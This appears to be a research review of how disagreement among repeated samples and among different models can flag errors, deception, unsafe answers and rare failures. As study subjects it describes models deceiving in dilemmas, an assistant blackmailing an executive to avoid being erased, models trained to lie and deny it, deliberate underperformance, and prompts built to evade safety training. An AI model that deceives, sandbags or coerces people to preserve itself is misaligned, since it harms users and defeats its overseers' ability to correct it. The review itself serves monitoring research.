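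The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective sample size from 1.88 to 3.83. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding models whose errors are independent is of limited use if those models make many more errors.

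The effective sample size also describes only the variance of an average, not how often every model fails at once. For example, suppose three models answer questions that fall into four equal groups. In one case, models 1 and 2 fail on the first group, 1 and 3 on the second, 2 and 3 on the third, and none on the fourth. In another, all three fail on the first group, and a different model fails alone on each of the other groups. In both cases, each model fails on half the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter, so the correlation between any two models is zero. But all three never fail together in the first case, while they do so on a quarter of the questions in the second.

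Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 5.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. This is more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though the estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems. Voting among the models cannot produce the right answer on such problems, but a monitor can still flag them if the wrong answers differ.

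### Evidence that a different model helps

Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors seldom carry over from one model to another. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama may have answered correctly, given a different wrong answer, or given the same wrong answer in only some samples. In each case, comparing samples from the two models could have revealed a conflict.

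To improve their probe using this finding, they trained another probe on a second model's activations as that model processed the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. Much of the benefit may come from using a stronger second model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, while adding Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, raised it to 0.869.

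In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give one model's answer to a second model and measure how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's tokens. The method needs no trained probe. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently but wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigned that answer a low probability. On MMLU, the method's AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The advantage was less consistent on trivia questions. They also note that semantic entropy can do better than their method, although it takes much more computation.

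*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports the most favorable results for comparing answers across models. Liu had four models from different developers solve each problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by one of them, Qwen3-235B. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, this method selected a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among Qwen's own 12 solutions. On GPQA, the difference was 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant.

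The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models of different families. By the formula above, four samples of one model are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and one sample from each of four models of different families is equivalent to 1.7.

### Why the results differ

Liu's correlation across families is higher than Kohli's 0.391, so the two studies do not conflict about how independent models are, but they compare the panel with different alternatives. Kohli shows that nine models are far less reliable than nine independent voters and hardly better than the best single model. Liu shows that four models are better than repeated samples from one, but acknowledges that voting may not beat the best member when the models differ greatly in strength. Someone whose monitor samples one model repeatedly could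 therefore gain from adding others, even if the gain is much smaller than the number of models suggests.

The format of the answer matters too. On a true-or-false claim there is only one wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong always agree. On an open mathematics problem, they can give different wrong numbers. Liu's model of voting expresses this for a panel of M models as

chance that all give the same wrong answer = (chance that all are wrong) × s^M,

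where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 10% of questions, they are unanimously wrong on about 6.6% when s = 0.9, but on less than 0.1% when s = 0.3.

The next table compares unanimous answers in the two studies. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The shares of unanimous answers for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are calculated from other rates that Liu reports.

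| Panel and questions | Possible answers | Unanimous | Wrong when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs | 3 | 32% | 9.1% |
| Four models, MATH-500 | Open | 85% | 0.5% |
| Four models, GPQA | 4 | 13% | 23.1% |
| Four models, MMLU-Pro | 10 | 48% | 29.8% |

Unanimous answers were wrong more often with ten options than with four, so the number of options is not the whole explanation. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Liu traced unanimous errors on GPQA to shared habits, such as reporting a chemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another, but there were only about six such errors on 26 unanimous questions. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was also just 37%. Ding found that one panel member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on about 63% of a smaller set of GPQA questions, so the way Liu ran the models may have lowered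 their scores.

Models also concentrate on particular wrong options in other multiple-choice tests. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model on 90.5%. In Ding's small check of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance.

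Some apparent shared errors come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Several of the hardest Colombian questions referred to documents that the models had not received. Such cases make the models' errors look more alike than they are, particularly when errors are few.

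A check for unsafe behavior often ends in a verdict of safe or unsafe, which makes it more like a true-or-false claim than an open mathematics problem. If an action is unsafe, every model that misses the danger will give the same wrong verdict, "safe". Comparing the actions that different models propose can reveal more differences, though many will be harmless. In either case, the developer's name is a poor guide to which second model to use. Results varied widely between pairs of models in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, which suggests measuring each pair's accuracy and shared errors on labeled examples of the task.

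## Experiments on deception

Whether repeated sampling can expose deception depends on how stable the deception is. If it is unstable, small differences between chains will often lead the model back to an honest answer, and the samples will disagree. If it is a settled policy learned in training, every sample will contain the same lie, and comparing them won't reveal it. Researchers have found some evidence of instability, but most of it comes from situations in which the model is honest in some runs, so it barely tests the case of a settled policy.

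### Moral dilemmas answered several times

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) makes the main case for instability. The researchers gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and the person can either correct the manager or accept the praise. Honesty has a cost the researchers could vary, in this case the loss of a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. Some dilemmas came from their own set, DoubleBind, and others from an existing set, DailyDilemmas, to which they added similar costs.

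The experiments tested open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When the models had to choose immediately, they favored the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning first generally made them more honest.

To measure stability, the researchers sampled five chains per dilemma at temperature 1. They grouped the dilemmas by the first chain's recommendation and counted how often the other four chains reached the opposite recommendation. This flip rate was much higher for deceptive recommendations than for honest ones. Deceptive recommendations also flipped much more often than honest ones when the researchers paraphrased the dilemmas or added a little random noise to the model's activations while it reasoned. They conclude that deception is "metastable", meaning that small disturbances easily end it, and suggest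 that deceptive answers occupy a smaller region of the model's internal states than honest ones.

However, the experiment measures advice, so its results are only indirect evidence about a model's own lies. A model that recommends accepting undeserved praise is openly suggesting that someone deceive a third party, without misleading its own user. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations may not show what a model would do under stress.

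### Why deceptive answers flip more often

Deceptive answers can flip more often than honest ones simply because they are rarer. Suppose that on every dilemma, each run has a 20% chance of ending in deception. Each further run is then honest 80% of the time, so the flip rate is 80% after a deceptive first answer and 20% after an honest one, even though neither kind of answer is especially unstable.

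The argument also holds if the chance of deception, p, varies between dilemmas. In two runs on the same dilemma, a deceptive answer followed by an honest one is exactly as likely as the reverse. If p̄ is the overall share of deceptive answers, then

flip rate of deceptive answers = average of p(1 − p) / p̄,

flip rate of honest answers = average of p(1 − p) / (1 − p̄).

When both rates are above zero, the first is (1 − p̄)/p̄ times the second. In each row of the next table, 20% of all answers are deceptive.

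| Chance of deception | Deceptive answers that flip | Honest answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every dilemma | 80% | 20% |
| 40% on half the dilemmas, 0% on the rest | 60% | 15% |
| 100% on a tenth, 11% on the rest | 44% | 11% |
| 100% on a fifth, 0% on the rest | 0% | 0% |

The ratio is four to one in the first three rows, even though the third includes dilemmas on which the model always deceives. The ratio therefore measures only how common deception is. The flip rates themselves are more informative. Yuan and colleagues found that a large proportion of deceptive answers flipped, so most deception in their dilemmas was inconsistent.

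The base-rate argument weakens the claim that deception is inherently fragile, but resampling can still be useful. A monitor could flag an answer when at least three of four further runs contradict it. In the first row, this monitor would flag 82% of deceptive first answers and 3% of honest ones, because deception is the less common behavior on every dilemma. The monitor would fail on dilemmas where most or all runs are deceptive.

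Paraphrasing and noise could have an additional effect, because they change the input or the computation and might push the model toward honesty. If so, the overall share of deceptive answers should fall:

fall in the deceptive share = p̄ × (flip rate of deceptive answers) − (1 − p̄) × (flip rate of honest answers).

Suppose 20% of answers were deceptive at first, and the disturbance flips 60% of these and 15% of the honest ones. Then 12% of all answers flip in each direction, and the share of deceptive answers stays at 20%. From this starting point, the disturbance makes the model more honest overall only if deceptive answers flip at more than four times the rate of honest ones. Some of the paraphrases also reversed the order of the two options. The models tended to prefer the second option, so order probably caused some of the flips.

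### Other evidence of instability

Yuan and colleagues made other measurements that depend less on the base rate. In one, they stopped each chain after every sentence and made the model choose at that point. In half of the chains, reasoning had changed the model's immediate answer from honest to deceptive, and in the other half from deceptive to honest. In Gemma 3 4B, runs of consecutive honest choices were longer than runs of deceptive ones, and chains that ended in deception switched between honest and deceptive choices more often than chains that ended in honesty.

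Using equal numbers removes part of the base-rate effect, but the model's general preference for honesty remains and could interrupt deceptive chains more often than honest ones. The test also leaves out dilemmas on which the model favored deception both before and after reasoning, where deception is most likely to be stable. In a control comparison, Yuan and colleagues looked only at stretches favoring the option that the model finally rejected. These stretches were short for both honesty and deception, and their lengths did not differ significantly.

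The researchers tested their explanation more directly by comparing the model's internal states. They took two chains that led to the same recommendation and recorded the activations just before each final choice. They moved from one set of activations to the other in small steps and checked whether the model would still make that choice. If deceptive states form small, separate regions, the path between two of them should sometimes pass through states that are not deceptive.

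| Model | Paths between honest states that kept the choice | Paths between deceptive states that kept the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 84% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 50% |

This is better evidence than the flip rates, because rarity alone would not make deceptive states fall into separate regions. But only two of the four models showed the difference without added noise. Noise also mostly had no significant effect when models chose without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because they added noise only once in that test, whereas it accumulates in a long chain.

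Another experiment tested whether the reasoning reveals the decision. Gemini 3 Flash had to predict the decision from chains written by Gemma 3 27B, each cut off before it stated the decision. Half of the chains led to deception. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Many chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons, even when the final choice was deceptive.

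Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive chains and only about 3% of the honest ones, so the chains did contain some information about deception. In a balanced sample, about 95% of its predictions of deception would be correct (0.53/0.56), though it would miss nearly half of the deceptive chains. The gap in accuracy between honest and deceptive chains was smaller in a second test, which used the first 1,000 words of each chain. Accuracy on honest and deceptive chains was 95% and 70% for Gemma 27B, 99% and 81% for Qwen3 30B, and 93% and 73% for Olmo 3 7B. Many of these excerpts revealed the decision, so the results are hard to compare with those of the first test. A monitor that compares only the reasoning could still miss disagreements that are obvious from the final choices.

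### Where a chain turns deceptive

Resampling from the middle of a chain can show when deception becomes likely. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) kept a chain fixed up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception. They repeated this at an average of 14 to 15 points per chain, concentrating on the places where the share changed most.

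The experiments use five purpose-built environments that reward deception without instructing the model to deceive. In a card game, players can lie about the cards they put down. A maze guide earns more if the route is longer, and an investment adviser earns the highest commission on the worst product. A car seller knows about hidden defects, and a job candidate can invent a better competing offer. The program running each environment has access to the true state, so it can label each outcome by a fixed rule.

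A commitment juncture is a sentence that changes the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. With 50 continuations at each point, a 30-point change is about three standard errors in the worst case. The experiments used GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of chains with a juncture and the juncture's average position, where 50% is halfway through the chain.

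| Model | Deceptive chains with a sharp rise | Position | Honest chains with a sharp fall | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

In three of the four models, most deceptive chains had no sharp rise. The results also varied widely between environments. A sharp rise occurred in 81.8% of Qwen-7B's deceptive maze chains but only 2.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's deceptive investment chains.

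Models with many sharp rises in the share of deceptive continuations tended to have few sharp falls, which may be another base-rate effect. If 80% of continuations are deceptive at the start, the share has to rise by only 20 points in a chain that ends in deception, but fall by 80 in one that ends honestly. GPT-OSS-20B's results would make sense if it often favored deception from the start. When a chain has no juncture, then, the model may have been inclined to deceive before it began reasoning, or the inclination may have grown gradually.

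The junctures suggest that a monitor should sample whole chains rather than only their endings. Continuations that start after the juncture will mostly contain the same deception, so their agreement is not reassuring, while those that start earlier can still disagree about whether to deceive. A classifier that used only the chain's wording did poorly in an environment it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of at most 0.54. One that used activations and measurements of which earlier text the model was attending to reached 0.70 to 0.76.

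Merrill and Srivastava's selection of cases favors disagreement. They sampled each situation repeatedly and kept it only if they found both an honest and a deceptive chain. With n samples, the chance of keeping a situation is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model deceives with probability p in a given situation, the chance that ten samples include both honest and deceptive chains is 99.8% for p = 0.5 but only about 10% for p = 0.99. At p = 1 the chance is zero, so the data contain no situation in which the model always deceives. Requiring both kinds of chain makes sense for studying what separates them, but the results cannot show how common consistent deception is. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar filter, discarding any prompt that fails to produce both a truthful and a deceptive response after repeated attempts.

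The fixed rules can also label errors caused by poor ability as deception. In the maze, any move off a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the map. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge this and note that their labels don't establish intent.

### Resampling a blackmail decision

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used resampling to find which sentences in a chain affect the outcome. In their main scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to erase it that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and resampled 100 times from each sentence. Blackmail is an unsafe action that need not involve deception, but the method applies to deception too.

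After a sentence is removed, the model may express the same idea later in its reasoning. The researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, then measured how much the distribution of outcomes changed. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. One chain can therefore sound more alarming than another even when the model is likely to act the same way in both.

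The blackmail chains were also stable when the researchers inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern written by a person or another model, which changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences sampled from the same model at the same point in the chain had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An inserted sentence may therefore have to fit the model's own reasoning to change the outcome. Because every original chain ended in blackmail, the experiment does not show how often independent runs would have disagreed.

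In another experiment, multiple-choice questions included a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model give that answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each they found a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint. As they copied more of the chain, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. A monitor that looks for one decisive sentence would miss this influence.

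The method needs outcomes that vary between runs, because identical outcomes leave nothing to compare. For a study of bias in hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues chose the model Qwen3-8B because its answers varied considerably. They then kept eight prompts on which it recommended an interview 46% of the time on average.

### Inconsistent answers to hard and easy questions

Researchers can also compare answers to different questions that depend on the same fact. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, call deception a "strategic inconsistency", in which a model gives a true answer in one context and a false one in another to serve a hidden goal. In their opening example, about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, the deceptive model answers "Intel" to the plain question and "AMD" to a user who professes loyalty to AMD, in all three runs. Repeated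 samples of either prompt would give the same answer, so only a comparison between prompts would reveal the change. In the same example, answers that vary from run to run indicate guessing.

In the experiment, 16 models received lists of who can contact whom and answered whether one person could reach another through a series of contacts. In some lists, a link was missing, so the right answer was no. Each model then answered a question about a shorter part of the series with the same missing link. The behavior score is the share of cases in which the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The answer to the short question counts as the model's belief.

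A model could easily get this score through lack of ability. If it can always solve short questions but guesses on long ones, its behavior score is 0.5 without any deception. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and therefore combine the behavior score with an intention score. Before a correction for models that simply prefer the word "yes" or "no", the intention score is

ln(share of complete series answered correctly / share of broken series answered correctly).

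A model that guesses evenly scores zero, while one that tends to invent missing links scores above zero. Both scores generally rose as the lists grew longer, and they were strongly correlated across models. Wu and colleagues take high values of both as strong evidence of deception.

However, a model that overlooks missing links in long lists would also score highly on both measures. Suppose it answers correctly for 95% of complete lists but only 40% of lists with a missing link, and always answers the short question correctly. Its behavior score is 0.6 and its intention score is ln(0.95/0.40) = 0.86. The same mistake raises both scores, so their correlation doesn't show that the model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one. The scores also became high at longer list lengths for stronger models than for weaker ones, as one would expect if the cause were limited ability.

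### The missing ground truth

To test a deception monitor, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples do not yet exist for strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex, like that of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply be responding to the name. Its response could be perfectly consistent across samples, but this would not show that strategic deception is equally consistent.

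A model may also be playing a role. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, the instructions describe a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as in a novel. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, although the model may have thought it was being asked to write fiction.

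Instructions can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was the model Qwen, it usually maintained this under questioning. They think the instructions may have changed its belief about its identity, in which case its answers were false but sincere.

Researchers often check what a model believes by asking about it in several ways and looking for consistent answers. Smith and colleagues point out that this may fail if the model is keeping up a lie, because its answers could then be consistent too. The cases hardest for a disagreement monitor to detect are therefore also the hardest for researchers to label.

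A run can be labelled deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning chain that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models but incomplete, because any deception the model doesn't write down would count as honest. In every set-up it examined, *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, found scheming actions without corresponding evidence in the reasoning. This could also make labels inconsistent across repeated samples. If an agent takes the same misleading action twice but writes down its motive only once, a judge relying on the chains might label one run deceptive and the other honest.

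### Tests of other detectors on trained lies

No published experiment appears to have tested whether disagreement among samples can detect a deliberate lie that a model repeats in every run. The closest tests use other signals. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models state how likely their answers were to be true. The two benchmarks put models under pressure but did not instruct them to give false answers. A judge model read the chains and labeled each response as deceptive or not. A low stated probability distinguished deceptive responses from the others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

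They also averaged the probabilities of the tokens each model had written. This average is closer to a measure of disagreement, because a low probability means the model would often have written something else. It worked less well than stated belief for both models.

Both signals failed on a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the user's message contained a female name. The model's average stated probability for its false answers was 0.87, and every score tested had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56. Asad and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it believed these answers, so the result may not apply to a model that knows it is lying.

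In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to make sure that their models knew their denials were false. They trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to hold a belief or follow a practice and deny it when asked. One treats the user as female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. Its reasoning chain states both the belief and the decision to deny it. They left out a fourteenth model because it did not lie consistently enough, so their selection, unlike Merrill and Srivastava's, favors stable deception.

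The researchers tested four detectors, none of which measures disagreement among samples. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A judge that read the chains reached 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose chains revealed the hidden belief. When chains reveal the belief this openly, reading one is enough, without comparing it to others.

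Benchmarks of newer models report how often a model deceives, but usually not how consistently it does so across repeated runs of the same task. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software tasks, with one response to each task in English and one in Chinese. In its category of passive deception, it classed 44% of GPT-5.5's responses as deceptive and none of Claude Opus 4.8's. These rates don't show whether GPT-5.5 deceives in some runs on every task or in every run on some tasks. Repeated sampling could reveal the first pattern as disagreement between runs.

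Cooney and colleagues' models would suit a direct test. Researchers could sample ten answers to each question about the hidden behavior and to similar questions that the model answers honestly, then calculate the AUROC of semantic entropy. As with self-consistent errors, the AUROC could not exceed 0.5 if the model always gave the same denial. Disagreement might work better on one of the other models, which invents academic citations that could vary between runs. Another model deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in other languages. Ten English samples might all contain the same wrong answer, but asking the same question in French could expose the error.

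## Unsafe answers, agent actions and rare failures

Unsafe answers are easier to label than lies. A judge can read a response and decide whether it helps with a harmful request without knowing what the model believes. This lets researchers count how often a model switches between refusing and complying when given the same request repeatedly.

### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen's stability index is the share of the 20 responses that have the most common label, so it measures agreement among the labels rather than among the responses themselves.

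Across all 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed among the five runs at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
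| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

More seeds would probably have raised these figures. If a model complies in 5% of its runs and refuses in the rest, five runs include both behaviors only about 23% of the time.

Some of the label changes come from the judge. Larsen measured this on requests for which all five responses at temperature 0 were identical, so any difference in labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen2.5. At least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 were therefore judge noise. The number could be much higher, because the same rate over all 876 requests would produce about 51 changes.

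Other changes depend on where the judge draws the line between refusal and partial compliance. On average across the four models, the label changed for 24.9% of requests, but only 11.4% received both full compliance and something less. Larsen also had a second judge label the responses of two models. The share of requests whose label changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed. This filter may also remove borderline responses, so the drop can't be attributed to judge noise alone.

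### What instability says about a request

For unstable requests, the right response tended to be unclear. In Llama's responses, the average stability index was 0.57 for 112 requests about copyrighted material and 0.99 for 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A monitor that sent the least stable requests to a human reviewer would therefore send mostly copyright requests, which are rarely the most dangerous.

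Larsen also found that within each model, stability fell as the compliance rate rose, with correlations of −0.47 to −0.70, and concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests. Much of this correlation follows from the definition of the stability index. The models refused 79% to 93% of the time, so most requests had compliance rates below one half, where more compliance necessarily means less agreement. Above one half, the relationship reverses, and a request that the model always answers has an index of 1, the same as one it always refuses.

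Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced at least one full compliance. Larsen calculates that for half of these 454, a user would need two or fewer attempts on average to get one, which implies that the model fully complied in at least half of its runs.

A model can also respond consistently to each wording of a request but treat some wordings differently from others. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested paraphrases of 2,000 prompts that sound risky but are meant to be harmless. At temperature 0, models accepted some wordings and refused close paraphrases. Repeating one wording at that temperature would rarely reveal this inconsistency. But the paper's test for similar meaning was fairly loose, so some paraphrases may have changed the request enough to justify a different response.

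Larsen's models are small, and larger ones may be more stable. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7, answered 270 user questions about security and privacy ten times each. The models were consistent on 90% to 97% of the questions. But the users were asking for advice, and a question counted as consistent if its answers mostly supported one another, so the result is little evidence about the stability of refusals.

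### Semantic entropy on manipulated prompts

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a test of whether semantic entropy can detect prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. AI agents did nearly all of the design, analysis and writing. The hypothesis was that such a prompt creates a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow instructions, so its samples would be a mixture of refusals, compliance and hedged answers, which would have high entropy.

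The method missed 85% to 98% of the manipulated prompts in tests on Llama and Qwen models, and simpler measures of variation did better. The responses were uniform in 73% to 97% of the missed cases, which Trehan and Chopra attribute to well-trained models refusing in almost the same words every time.

When the model refuses in every sample, the lack of an alarm is a miss only if the monitor is meant to detect the prompt. A monitor for unsafe answers doesn't need to raise an alarm in that case, so the miss rate may understate how well the method detects them. But a model that complied in every sample would also have low entropy, and the reported rates do not separate such cases from refusals.

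The experiment used an unusual version of semantic entropy that grouped answers by numerical similarity instead of by whether they implied each other. Its results changed sharply with the grouping threshold. The agents also began to explain the failure only after the original hypothesis had failed, so the explanation needs a test on new data.

### Failures too rare to appear in ten samples

If a model fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs, ten samples contain a failure only about 1% of the time, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Yet a million such requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

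Rare failures are hard to find in testing but can be easier to catch as they happen. Suppose a model fails on one run in 1,000, and a system compares each run with nine others before using its output. If the chosen run is a failure, the other nine are all good 99.1% of the time, so the failure stands out. This works only if good runs seldom differ from one another, since otherwise false alarms will far outnumber real ones. The failures must also be spread across inputs, not concentrated on a few where the model fails every time.

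Developers also want to know before release how bad the rare cases will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance p that one run on it produces the unwanted behavior. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p, and a large deployment will include queries with a higher p than any in the test set. To forecast these, they convert p into a score,

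ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. The theory of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores,

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In a simplified example with two points, 1 in 100 test queries has a p above 0.001, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 0.01. The values of −ln p are then 6.9 and 4.6, so −ln p shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Extending the line gives a p of about 0.05 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 0.13 for the top 1 in 100,000.

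They tested the method on queries that asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, computed directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller test, they sampled at least 100 full responses per query and correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the highest p would exceed 0.5.

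Jones and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that give a model its job and personality. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that used all the scores. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no test prompt had raised that probability above 0.5, which is when forecasts matter most. The forecasts also depend on users' queries resembling the test queries, which may not hold if people adapt their queries to the model.

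### Estimating a rare failure by making it common

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling alone leads to a failure. They use importance sampling, which draws samples from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often and then corrects for the alteration. With N samples, the estimate is

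(1/N) × sum over failed samples of (probability under the original / probability under the copy).

Suppose the original fails once in a million runs and the copy once in ten, and every failing text is 100,000 times more likely under the copy. A hundred samples from the copy will contain about ten failures, each with a weight of 0.00001. The estimated failure rate for the original is then (10 × 0.00001)/100, or one in a million.

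The copy has to produce all the common kinds of failure. If it almost never produces the failures that make up half of the true probability, most estimates will be about half the correct value. When one of those failures does appear, its large weight can make the estimate far too high. Yang and colleagues therefore train the copy with an objective that rewards a measurable sign that the output is approaching the failure and penalizes departures from the original model's token probabilities. The penalty increases when the weights become too uneven.

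The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Most of the events they tested were a particular token appearing in an output of 10 to 50 tokens, because they could calculate the true probability of such events separately. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95% of estimates made from 128 samples of the trained copy were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples. Even counting these, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

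For more common events, training can use more computation than it saves. For example, three words appeared in a given order in about 1 of 400 outputs, and ordinary sampling estimated that probability with far less computation. Extending the method to real failures also requires a suitable training signal. For an agent that might gain elevated permissions and delete data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, but they did not test this. They cite a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimated the probability of harmful outputs at about 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

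Forecasting and importance sampling both need a definition of failure, so they extend the judged rate of bad runs to rare cases. A developer can use these methods to find out whether failures are common enough to require a better detector, but the methods don't improve disagreement as a detector.

### Repeating an agent's run

An agent's runs are hard to repeat because its actions change the environment. Once it has deleted a file or sent an email, a second run starts from a different situation. An operator can repeat whole runs in a copy of the environment, or sample the next action several times before the agent takes one. Copying a folder of code is easy, but copying a system that includes customers and other companies' servers may be impossible. Sampling the next action avoids this problem but checks only one step, and harm can come from a combination of steps that each look normal.

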